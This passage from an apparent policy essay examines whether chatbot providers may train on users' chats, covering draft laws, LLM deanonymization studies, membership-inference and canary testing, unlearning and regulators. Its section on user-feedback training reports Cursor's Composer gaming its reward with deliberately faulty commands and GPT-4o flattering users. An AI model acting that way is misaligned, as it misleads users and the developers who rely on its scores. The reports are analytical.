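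Test sets and statistics don't change a model's weights, but they influence what a provider trains on next. If a new model answers the teacher's question badly, developers can pay contractors to write a hundred similar conversations and train on those. Someone may also read what she wrote while preparing the test. For minors, the bill's parental consent rule would cover tests and statistics too.

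The bill has a separate clause on memory. A provider may use personal data "other than input data" to shape replies only if the user has consented and the data is necessary for something the user expressly requested. The teacher's own words are input data, so the chatbot could look them up later. A note that she is anxious about losing her job would be an inference. The bill counts inferences as personal data, so the provider would apparently need her request and consent to use the note. Article 16 does not restrict memory but gives users the right to copy and delete their chat history.

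Synthetic data is the hardest case. A model could rewrite the teacher's conversation as one between a fictional nurse with diabetes and his manager, and the provider could train on that version, which would contain nothing the teacher typed. The bill forbids processing a chat log "for training purposes", which seems to cover the rewriting. But a company could answer that the bill defines training by the use of input data, and that the fictional chat contains none. China's regulators considered synthetic data, since Article 11 requires providers to assess its safety, but Article 16 doesn't mention it.

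Research on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, uses a much stricter definition. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) treat anything derived from an encrypted message as the message itself. Under this standard, an outsider may not learn even the message's first letter, so statistics and synthetic data would count as disclosures. They conclude that companies cannot train shared models on encrypted messages and still offer real end-to-end encryption.

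A chatbot provider usually has to read a message to answer it, so it couldn't meet this standard. Legislators could still apply the idea to training by treating anything derived from a chat as part of the chat. That would cover synthetic data made from chats, but it might also prevent a provider from using even a count of Spanish-language questions to decide what its next model should learn.

### De-identified chats

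Many privacy laws exempt data that no longer identifies anyone. China's Personal Information Protection Law excludes anonymized information, so a companion service could argue that Article 16 no longer applies to a chat once the chat is anonymized. The American bill's training rule protects both personal data and chat logs, but only its definition of personal data excludes de-identified data. Removing the teacher's name would therefore not let the provider train on her conversation, although a company might argue that a log no longer linked to an account doesn't belong to "a user".

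A rule that exempted de-identified chats would need a test for them. The bill's test for de-identified data is whether anyone could reasonably link it to a person. The bill also describes stronger safeguards, including a public promise not to re-identify anyone, but the draft joins its options with "or" and requires these safeguards only under the last one. A company could apparently rely on its own judgement that a record is not linkable, without promising anything.

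The teacher's conversation shows how easily that judgement can go wrong. Even without her name, it describes a physics teacher on a small island who coaches a girls' rowing team that has just won a regional title. The school's website probably lists its staff, and the local newspaper probably named the winning coach, so two searches would connect her name to her epilepsy diagnosis. Removing the island's name as well would make the search longer, but few physics teachers anywhere coached a winning girls' rowing team that month.

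Each of these details applies to many people, but the combination may apply to only one. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, cite the classic result that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans. People once needed structured data or a lot of time to identify someone from such combinations. Language models that can search the web can now do it from ordinary prose.

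Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on interviews about how scientists use AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. Li selected the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and had a model search for the publications. Each search took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. She found the right publication for six of the interviews. Some were dissertations, which have one author and so identify the person interviewed. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

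Larger tests found higher identification rates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per person. The researchers note that people who publish their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to identify than most.

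Wen and Li created 822 fictional interviews based on real people with public web pages, so that they could check every answer. They masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews where models had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The rate was much lower for real interviews: Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of Anthropic's 1,250, or 3.4%.

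The closest evidence about chatbots is *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026). Pham, Sheils and colleagues asked whether a provider could link an anonymous conversation to one of its known users. Their program converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the most similar earlier conversation whose author was known. They set the threshold for a match so that the program wrongly matched at most 10% of the users who were not in the records.

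At that setting, the program linked at least one conversation to the right person for about 50% to 75% of people using coding agents and up to 10% of people using a general chatbot. The coding figure is rough because that group had only about 30 known users. Tools that rewrote the prompts to hide names and personal style made almost no difference.

Providers are well placed to re-identify chats because they keep users' ordinary chats, with names attached, alongside the de-identified copies, though that doesn't mean they try. As linking gets easier, fewer chats will pass a legal test based on what someone could "reasonably" link to a person, and a chat that passed in 2022 may not pass now. A stranger probably couldn't trace most de-identified chats, but the exemption for them doesn't protect people with unusual jobs, rare illnesses or a public role, who may also have the most to lose.

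### Whose data would replace users' chats

A provider that can't train on its users' chats still needs training data. King and colleagues note that developers admit they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they could, while more and more websites block the programs that collect it. Developers have therefore started paying to license private collections. Knodel and colleagues describe the same shortage and expect companies to turn to data they already hold, such as messages and documents in their other products.

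Training on scraped pages mainly affects the privacy of people who have no relationship with the provider. Someone whose address appears on an old club website, or whose illness a relative described on a forum, has no account with a training setting to switch off. The web also contains stolen data that hackers have published. The People-First Chatbot Act wouldn't restrict most training on scraped data, because its training rule covers only what people give to a chatbot.

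Some of the text on the web is chatbot conversations. Researchers have published WildChat, which contains nearly 3.2 million conversations after filtering out harmful content, and ShareChat, which contains more than 140,000 that users had shared. A provider could respect its own users' privacy by training on other people's chats instead. A rule that protected only a provider's own users would not prevent this, but the bill might, because its definition of input data isn't limited to the company's own chatbot.

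Licensing an archive intrudes on the privacy of the people who wrote it or appear in it. A forum's owner can sell access to twenty years of posts without paying or consulting the members who wrote about their divorces. Data bought from an email service or a company with records of customer support calls can be even more intimate. The bill would bar chatbot providers from selling chat logs, but other companies could still sell messages.

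Conversations written by paid contractors raise the fewest privacy concerns, because contractors know they are writing for an AI company and can invent the personal details. Developers already depend on them heavily. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal replies written by people or by existing models, and the company behind the code editor Cursor says most other developers use fixed datasets or paid raters. Contractors' conversations are less realistic, though, because someone paid to imagine a diagnosis will probably ask different questions from someone who has just received one.

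Developers already scrape nearly everything they can, so a ban would probably increase spending on licences and contractors more than it increased scraping. Privacy would improve if most of that money went to contractors. If developers spent it on archives of private messages, a ban might protect people who chose to use a chatbot while reducing the privacy of people who didn't.

### What developers gain from user data

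The best public measurements come from Cursor, whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the feature on whether programmers accept its suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day.

They wanted the model to make a suggestion only if the programmer was likely enough to accept it. In their simplified example, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for making a suggestion is:

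0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion scores higher on average than staying silent only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average score, so the model learns to stay silent when a suggestion is too unlikely to be accepted.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions.

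Users' reactions to a model's suggestions are hard to replace as training data. Cursor's training method works only with reactions to the current model, so the company releases new versions throughout the day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to collect each round of reactions. Old logs and contractors can't easily supply these reactions at that speed and scale. But Jackson and colleagues compared the new model with its predecessor, not with one trained on the choices of paid programmers, so their result doesn't show how much a ban would reduce the model's quality.

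Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that simulating a computer for training is much easier than simulating the person using it. In a test on users, training on real sessions brought modest but commercially useful gains. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster.

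Training on users' reactions can also reward behaviour that users don't want. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model Composer issued a faulty command, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by issuing faulty commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed and corrected both problems. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with its coding assistant Copilot, where maximising the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions.

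The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during training, software scores the model's replies on measures such as correctness, safety and how likely they are to please users. The weight of each measure shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour flattery because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too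 much attention to short-term feedback.

The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and newer data, and its early assessment was that each change might have contributed. It still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A training ban would have kept the clicks out of the model's training, at least where OpenAI paired them with conversations, but it might not have stopped the release. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, and the results for ratings, preferences and usage were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. The user tests relied on aggregate statistics, which neither the American bill nor Article 16 restricts for adults.

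### Competition

If user data makes products better, a ban could protect the companies that are already ahead. They have models trained on years of conversations, and a newcomer could no longer catch up by learning from its own users. Cursor, a smaller company, did so. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 model scored 63.2% on the company's own programming benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both at their highest settings. The article doesn't separate the effect of user data from that of Cursor's other training. A large company can also more easily pay for substitutes, such as archives and work by contractors.

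The People-First Chatbot Act would remove part of this advantage. It restricts what a provider does with chats no matter when it collected them, so the old logs would also be off limits unless users agreed. But the act doesn't require companies to withdraw models already trained on chats. A company could use such a model to write training examples for its successor, which would pass on some of what the old model learned.

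Allowing training also favours the largest companies, because they have the most users. According to King and colleagues, ChatGPT had more than half of the American chatbot market in 2025, so without a ban OpenAI would keep collecting more conversations than its rivals. Whether a ban would help or hurt the leaders depends on how quickly old data becomes less useful. Cursor's method needs reactions to the current model, so old logs are almost useless for it and a ban would remove the leaders' advantage. Old conversations remain useful as fine-tuning examples, so for that purpose a ban covering only new chats would help the leaders.

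A ban limited to chats would also favour Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can draw on data from their other services, over Anthropic and most newcomers, which have little user data besides conversations. The bill has this gap because it defines training in terms of what people give a chatbot. Senator Markey's bill avoids it for minors by covering their personal data in general.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection. A Chinese provider could go on training on its users at home while American companies had to ask theirs for permission. The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, so a foreign provider would in principle face the same rule for its American users. But the rule would be hard to enforce against a company with no American offices, even with proof of a breach. The bill also defines a user as an individual, regardless of where that person lives, so an American company might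 have to ask its users abroad as well.

Legislators can choose whether a rule covers foreign providers. Latham & Watkins notes that the companion measures don't mention them, while China's earlier regulation on generative AI expressly covers them. A rule based on the user's location would treat every provider in that market equally, but providers could still face different rules elsewhere.

The strength of the competition argument depends on how much providers need the data, and their conduct suggests that they can manage without most of it. Their business contracts already exclude training by default, and Anthropic was one of the leading developers before it made training the default for consumer chats. Still, Anthropic presumably expected the conversations to be worth the criticism.

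## Detecting a violation and undoing it

A chatbot's ordinary replies give few clues about whether its provider has obeyed a training ban. Regulators can look for evidence inside the company, but users and researchers have to rely on the model's behaviour. Finding a breach still leaves the problem of what the model has already learned.

### Records inside the company

Before a model trains on a conversation, a program copies the conversation from the app's storage. Other programs discard unsuitable chats, remove names from the rest and save the results in training files. Engineers list these files in the settings of a training run, which produces a new version of the model. The record of these steps is called the data's lineage. A good record gives each file's source, date, the program that made it and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it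 changes if the contents change.

An inspector with these records can list the files used in the model's training runs and check whether any came from users' chats. The total size of the files should also match the amount of text the runs processed, allowing for files used more than once. A large gap suggests that a file is missing from the list.

An inspector can also start from accounts that the rule protects, such as children's, and search the training files for their conversations. If 1% of protected accounts were in the files, a random sample of 300 protected accounts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the figure were 0.1%, the inspector would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

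De-identifying training copies by removing account details, as Anthropic does, makes this search harder because it also removes the label an inspector would look for. The inspector could search for the wording of the chats instead, but only for chats the provider still has in users' accounts. This would also mean processing children's conversations in bulk to check whether they were used in training.

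Access logs record which employees and programs opened the chat storage, and when. They can reveal a bulk copy that is missing from the lineage records, though not what happened to the copy afterwards.

The GDPR lets regulators demand information from a company and access its premises and equipment. It also requires the company to show that it complies, so missing records count against it. An inspection can confirm what a chatbot's replies only suggest. South Korea's regulator found that Scatter Lab had left names and addresses in the messages it used for its chatbot Iruda, although the company had claimed otherwise.

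But a company can falsify its records. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how to forge a training log. A model trains on small batches of data, and each batch changes the weights slightly. For every batch that contained a disputed example, the forger finds another batch without it that would have changed the weights almost identically, and logs that one instead. Anyone who repeats the training from the log ends up with nearly the same model. The demonstration used small image classifiers, and forging a log for a large language model would take far more computation. A dishonest company would probably find it easier to leave a file off the list.

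### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues did this using only the model's predictions in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second model to recognize how predictions on training examples differ from predictions on other examples. They tested the method on models that included classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where simply being in the data is sensitive.

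The simplest test for whether a language model was trained on a text is to measure the model's loss on the text and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. The test's true positive rate is the share of training texts that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold catches more training texts but also produces more false alarms.

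Even a fairly low false positive rate can make most of a test's positive results wrong. Suppose users ask about 10,000 chats, and the provider trained on 100 of them. A test with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 60 of the 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 11% of the flagged chats would have been in the training data. A stricter test, with rates of 10% and 0.1%, would flag about ten chats from each group, so about half of the flagged chats would have been in the training data.

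Outsiders also have no reliable way to measure the false positive rate, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To prove that a provider trained on a text, the accuser has to show that the test would probably have come out differently if the provider hadn't. Retraining a large model without the text to find out is too expensive. The accuser could compare the text with others that weren't in the training data, but only the provider knows which older texts those are. Texts written after the model was trained weren't in the data, but they mention newer events and use newer words, so the test may be distinguishing texts by date rather than by whether the model trained on them.

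Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag examples that merely resemble something in the training data. They describe a company discrediting an auditor's test before a judge by showing how often it is wrong about similar examples. Chats would raise the same problem. Thousands of tenants ask chatbots to polish almost identical complaints about damp, and a model trained on one of those letters might give a low loss on all of them, so the test couldn't show whose letter the provider had used.

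Most of these objections don't apply when a company tests its own model, because it knows the training set and can hold back similar texts at random to measure both error rates. Before release, such tests can show how much the model reveals about its training data. They are less useful for catching a company that hides a dataset, because they rely on the company's own list of its training data.

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would support a sound proof. The first is extraction. A model that reproduces a long, unusual passage has almost certainly trained on it, but models memorize most chats too rarely for this to help. The second is a watermark, a hidden pattern that an owner adds to text before releasing it. Watermarks suit a publisher with thousands of articles better than a person with a few dozen chats. The third is a canary, a made-up sequence like those Carlini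 and colleagues used to measure memorization, which an individual user could plant more easily.

### Planting a string in one's own chats

A tester can make four lists of ten ordinary words. Taking one word from each list gives 10,000 possible strings. A random number generator chooses one, such as "heron copper ladder plum". The tester uses it in several private chats, always after the same words, perhaps "my allotment plot is called", and never uses the other 9,999 strings. When the provider releases a new model, the tester gives the model the same words and ranks all 10,000 strings by the probability it assigns to them.

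If the provider didn't train on the chats, the model's ranking doesn't depend on which string the generator chose. The planted string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1 in 10,000. This holds even though the model may well rank some strings higher because they sound more natural, such as "copper ladder" over "plum ladder", since the generator ignored that when choosing. The tester therefore knows the false positive rate without retraining anything or seeing the training data. A rank of tenth or better is weaker evidence, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. On the exposure scale, first place out of 10,000 scores 13.3 bits.

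Users can pool their results. If 1,000 people each plant a string, an average of 0.1 strings will come first by luck, and the chance of five or more doing so is about 1 in 13 million. But if only one string comes first and only that tester talks to the press, the 1 in 10,000 figure is misleading, because the chance that at least one string would come first by luck was almost 10%. Testers can avoid this by registering their word lists and the number of participants with a third party in advance.

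Mistakes described in the first four rows of the table can lead to a false accusation. The other four can hide a real violation.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The tester picks a favourite string or changes the lists later | The odds of 1 in 10,000 no longer apply | Choose at random and register the lists first |
| The string also appears in an email, a shared chat or a public post | The model may have learned it there | Use it only in private chats with one provider |
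| The chatbot's memory contains the string | The service supplies the string with the prompt, without any training | Test from another account with no memory |
| The tester rates a chat, or switches training off after planting the string | The provider's terms may allow it to train on the chat | Give no ratings and change the setting first |
| The string appears too rarely, or a filter removes it | The model trains on the chat without memorizing the string | Repeat the string in different chats and avoid digits |
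| The provider trains only on the chatbot's replies | Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the user's words | Ask the chatbot to repeat the string |
| The provider trains a separate classifier, or rewrites the chat as synthetic data | The chatbot's weights contain no trace of the string | None from outside |
| The provider doesn't show probabilities | The tester can't rank the strings | Ask a regulator to obtain them |

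A high rank can be strong evidence against a provider, but a low rank doesn't prove that it complied. The last row is the most common situation for ordinary users, because a chatbot app shows replies but not probabilities. A tester could give the model the four lists and repeatedly ask it to choose. If training had raised the planted string's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the model hadn't trained on the string, it would appear at least once in about a quarter of such experiments, so a single appearance would be weak evidence of training.

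Regulators are better placed to detect violations because they can open their own accounts, plant strings in them and require the company to provide the probabilities its models assign to those strings. Ireland's Data Protection Commission will need a method like this to check whether companies keep their promises not to train on private messages. It hasn't said how it will do so, but it could put random strings in the emails of test mailboxes, connect an agent to the mailboxes and examine the companies' later models.

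### Deleting data and deleting models

Deleting the chats is the easiest remedy. It stops the provider from using them again but doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them, so withdrawing consent after training does little.

Retraining without the chats removes their influence, and how much work this takes depends on when the provider used them. If the provider used them only in fine-tuning, it can go back to a saved copy of the model from before that stage and redo the training from there without them. If it used them in pre-training, it has to start from scratch. It would also have to retrain any later model trained on the first model's outputs.

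Regulators can also order a company to delete the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has done this several times. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt, to destroy the Facebook data it had obtained by deception and any algorithms or equations derived from it. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts and the facial recognition models. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over an app that collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It had to destroy the algorithms derived from the data and pay $1.5 million.

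These orders took away what the companies had gained from the data, which a fine may not do. But they concerned specialized models that few people would have missed. Withdrawing a leading chatbot model would disrupt hundreds of millions of users, and a regulator would hesitate to do that over a few thousand chats. Providers also replace their models often, sometimes within a year of release, so a slow case could end in an order to delete a model that nobody uses any more, unless the order also covered its successors.

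### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text, without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 parts, one removal takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full run. But 100 requests scattered at random would probably require retraining all 20 models, and each model is weaker because it learns from less data.

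Developers can instead adjust the finished model. They reverse the usual training step on the unwanted text to raise the loss on it, and continue ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. This takes much less computation, but experiments suggest that it often hides information without removing it.

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that compressing a model by quantization after unlearning can restore much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values so that the model needs less memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after rounding to 4 bits (16 possible values). These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding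 can undo the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.41 and the permitted values are 0.1 apart, both round to 0.4.

Deeb and Roger (2024) used a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and then asked about the others. The facts could not be worked out from one another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers. The model still recovered 88% of its original accuracy on those other facts, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

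Both tests date from 2024 and used models whose weights the researchers could change, which customers of a commercial chatbot can't do. Unlearning may therefore protect a person reasonably well as long as the provider keeps its weights secure. It offers much less protection if the weights leak. The problem was still open in October 2026, when the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, accepted that nobody had settled how people could get their details removed from a trained model, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

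To unlearn a private conversation, the provider has to keep a copy of the text to check against, which is also a drawback of filtering the conversation out of a chatbot's replies. Unlearning the text too aggressively can make the model give someone's exact words an unusually low probability, which also reveals that they were once in the training data.

### Opinion 28/2024

In the EU, national regulators choose among these remedies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked the board, among other things, how unlawful training affects what a company may later do with the model (*Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*).

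How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. If the company that unlawfully trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, regulators should decide case by case, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. They have to consider whether training and running the model are separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal ground for one affects the other. If a different company runs the model, regulators should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer obtained the data. A business that buys access to a model therefore can't ignore a public finding that the developer broke the law.

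If the developer anonymizes the model after the unlawful training, however, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the earlier breach should not make the later use unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. For a model to count as anonymous, the board requires an insignificant likelihood of getting personal data out of it, whether by a direct attack or through ordinary prompts.

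This could leave users with less than they expect. A provider could argue that the chance of extracting any user's conversation is insignificant. If a regulator agreed, the provider might have to pay a fine and delete the chats it had used unlawfully, but it could keep selling the model trained on them. But the provider would have to support its argument with tests and documents, and current evidence on extraction doesn't make that easy.

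Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) lists the remedies the board considers available. Regulators can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used data or particular people's records. They can also order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, depending on whether that is proportionate and whether the company could retrain instead. A company that can cheaply repeat its fine-tuning would find it hard to argue that such an order is disproportionate. The Italian regulator's decision against OpenAI, issued the same month as the board's opinion, did not order the company to delete a model.

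### How two regulators supervise developers

Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that it worked with technology companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The Commission assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other compliance documents. The process is voluntary and separate from a formal inquiry, and it aims to change products before they launch in Europe.

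Most of these engagements ended with recommendations. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that they improved companies' legal grounds for using data, explanations to users, efforts to use less data and protection of children. According to Woollacott (2026), 72% of the supervision decisions involved problems with transparency. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as fear of helping criminals evade fraud detection. The commission insists that companies inform people before using their data, and that a later explanation does not make up for failing to do so.

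Early supervision can prevent a violation that would be very hard to undo after training. It is less suited to detecting one, because a risk assessment written before launch describes what a company intends to do. An inspector would need the lineage records and access logs from training to check whether the company followed its plan.

The commission can also go to court. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to act against X, which was training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and later made the commitment permanent. The training was unusually easy to detect because X disclosed it in a user setting.

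In 2025, the ICO began supervising developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. It selected 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 8 October 2026, it announced that ten had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because it was formally investigating Grok.

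The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic now explains to people who don't use its services why it processes their personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has promised to update its privacy documents and legitimate interest assessment to cover the purposes of its training, its safety measures and the filters that exclude certain data. An inspector could use these documents to check a promised filter against the files it was supposed to clean, but they don't restrict training on users' chats.

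The promise about people's rights responds to an earlier ICO concern, reported in Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, that developers often ignored people's requests about their data and often built systems that made it hard to respond to them. The regulator is monitoring the new commitments and, Poireault reports, threatens to intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm.

But a better request form can't remove someone's words from a trained model. The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law and has raised this with the government, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). If ministers respond by relaxing the law, developers will have less to undo when they train on data they shouldn't have used. If they don't, the regulator will have to decide how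 far to enforce a right that developers can't yet fully honour.

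## Letting users choose: opt-in and opt-out

A training ban applies whatever users want. Most governments let users decide, so the default setting matters a lot because it applies to people who never choose. In the EU, a provider can get consent through opt-in but not through opt-out, so a provider that trains by default needs another legal ground, which in practice means legitimate interest.

### What EU law counts as consent

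The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. A company must be able to prove that it has consent, and people can withdraw it at any time.

Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without being penalized. A chatbot can answer a question without its provider training on it, so a provider that locked out everyone who refused training would almost certainly break this condition. In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar practice in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that people must be able to refuse uses of their data that a service doesn't need and still get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Meta then began offering Europeans a choice between ads based on their data and a monthly subscription. In April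 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that large platforms would usually not get valid consent by offering only those two options. The board was considering advertising, but a chatbot provider that let only subscribers refuse training would probably face the same objection.

Consent also has to be specific, so each purpose needs its own request. Someone may be happy for a provider to train on their questions about spreadsheets but not for contractors to read them. To give informed consent, people need to know at least who wants the data, why, and that they can change their minds. Many chatbot settings ask users to help "improve" the service. Christakis found that this word commonly covers at least four activities, so users who agree may not know what they have accepted.

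Under EU law, silence doesn't count as consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Planet49, whose online lottery used a pre-ticked box for accepting cookies. If someone leaves a tick in place, nobody can tell whether they read the words next to it. A training setting that is on by default has the same problem.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. But anything the company did lawfully before the withdrawal, including training, remains lawful.

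Using sensitive data requires explicit consent unless another exception applies. If an online service relies on consent, a parent has to agree for a child under 16, although each country can lower that age to 13. China's separate-consent rule for companion chatbots and the adult provisions of the People-First Chatbot Act impose broadly similar conditions.

### How much the default decides

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 20 million of them will change the training setting whether it is on or off by default.

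| Rule | What the 20 million do | Users whose chats the provider can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Switch training off | 80 million |
| Opt-in | Switch training on | 20 million |

The provider gets chats from four times as many people under opt-out as under opt-in, although the same number of users made a choice in both cases. If the people who would switch training off are not the ones who would switch it on, the default applies to the remaining 60 million.

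Experiments show that defaults can strongly affect some decisions. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% agreed, which suggests that opt-in hid how many people were willing. An opt-out setting for training on private conversations could similarly hide how many users object, and the only way to find out is to ask them with nothing preselected.

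The effect of defaults varies a lot between decisions. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 experiments with 73,675 participants. On average, opt-out raised agreement by 0.68 standard deviations compared with opt-in, which would turn 50% agreement into about 75%. Defaults had a larger effect when people took them as a recommendation, and users could reasonably see a chatbot company's default setting that way.

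Chatbot providers publish very little about how many users change the training setting, so the best evidence on opt-in comes from other requests for data. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies that asked patients to let researchers use their medical records. In April 2021, Apple started requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and the analytics company Flurry counted users' answers. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different cookie notices on a German shopping site.

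| Request | Sample | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Use medical records for research (Kho and colleagues) | 161,604 patients in 17 studies | 66.9% |
| Let an iPhone app track them, worldwide (Flurry, May 2021) | About 5.3 million daily users | 12% |
| Let an iPhone app track them, United States (Flurry, May 2021) | About 2.5 million daily users | 4% |
| Accept outside companies' cookies, with each purpose listed and none preselected (Utz and colleagues) | Experiments on more than 80,000 visitors | Under 0.1% |

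Opt-in rates evidently vary widely. Patients were answering a direct question about research that might help other patients, while visitors to the shop had come to buy something and could ignore the notice. Other firms that measured responses to Apple's prompt reported considerably higher rates than Flurry did, depending on which apps and users they counted. A request to train a chatbot on users' data would probably get a rate between the medical and the commercial ones, since some users would like a better chatbot and others distrust the company.

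Even a low opt-in rate could give a large provider plenty of conversations. If 4% of 100 million users agreed, it could train on the chats of four million people. A small company would find opt-in harder, because 4% of 50,000 users is only 2,000 people. WildChat collected its conversations by offering free access to a chatbot to people who explicitly agreed to share what they typed.

### What users know

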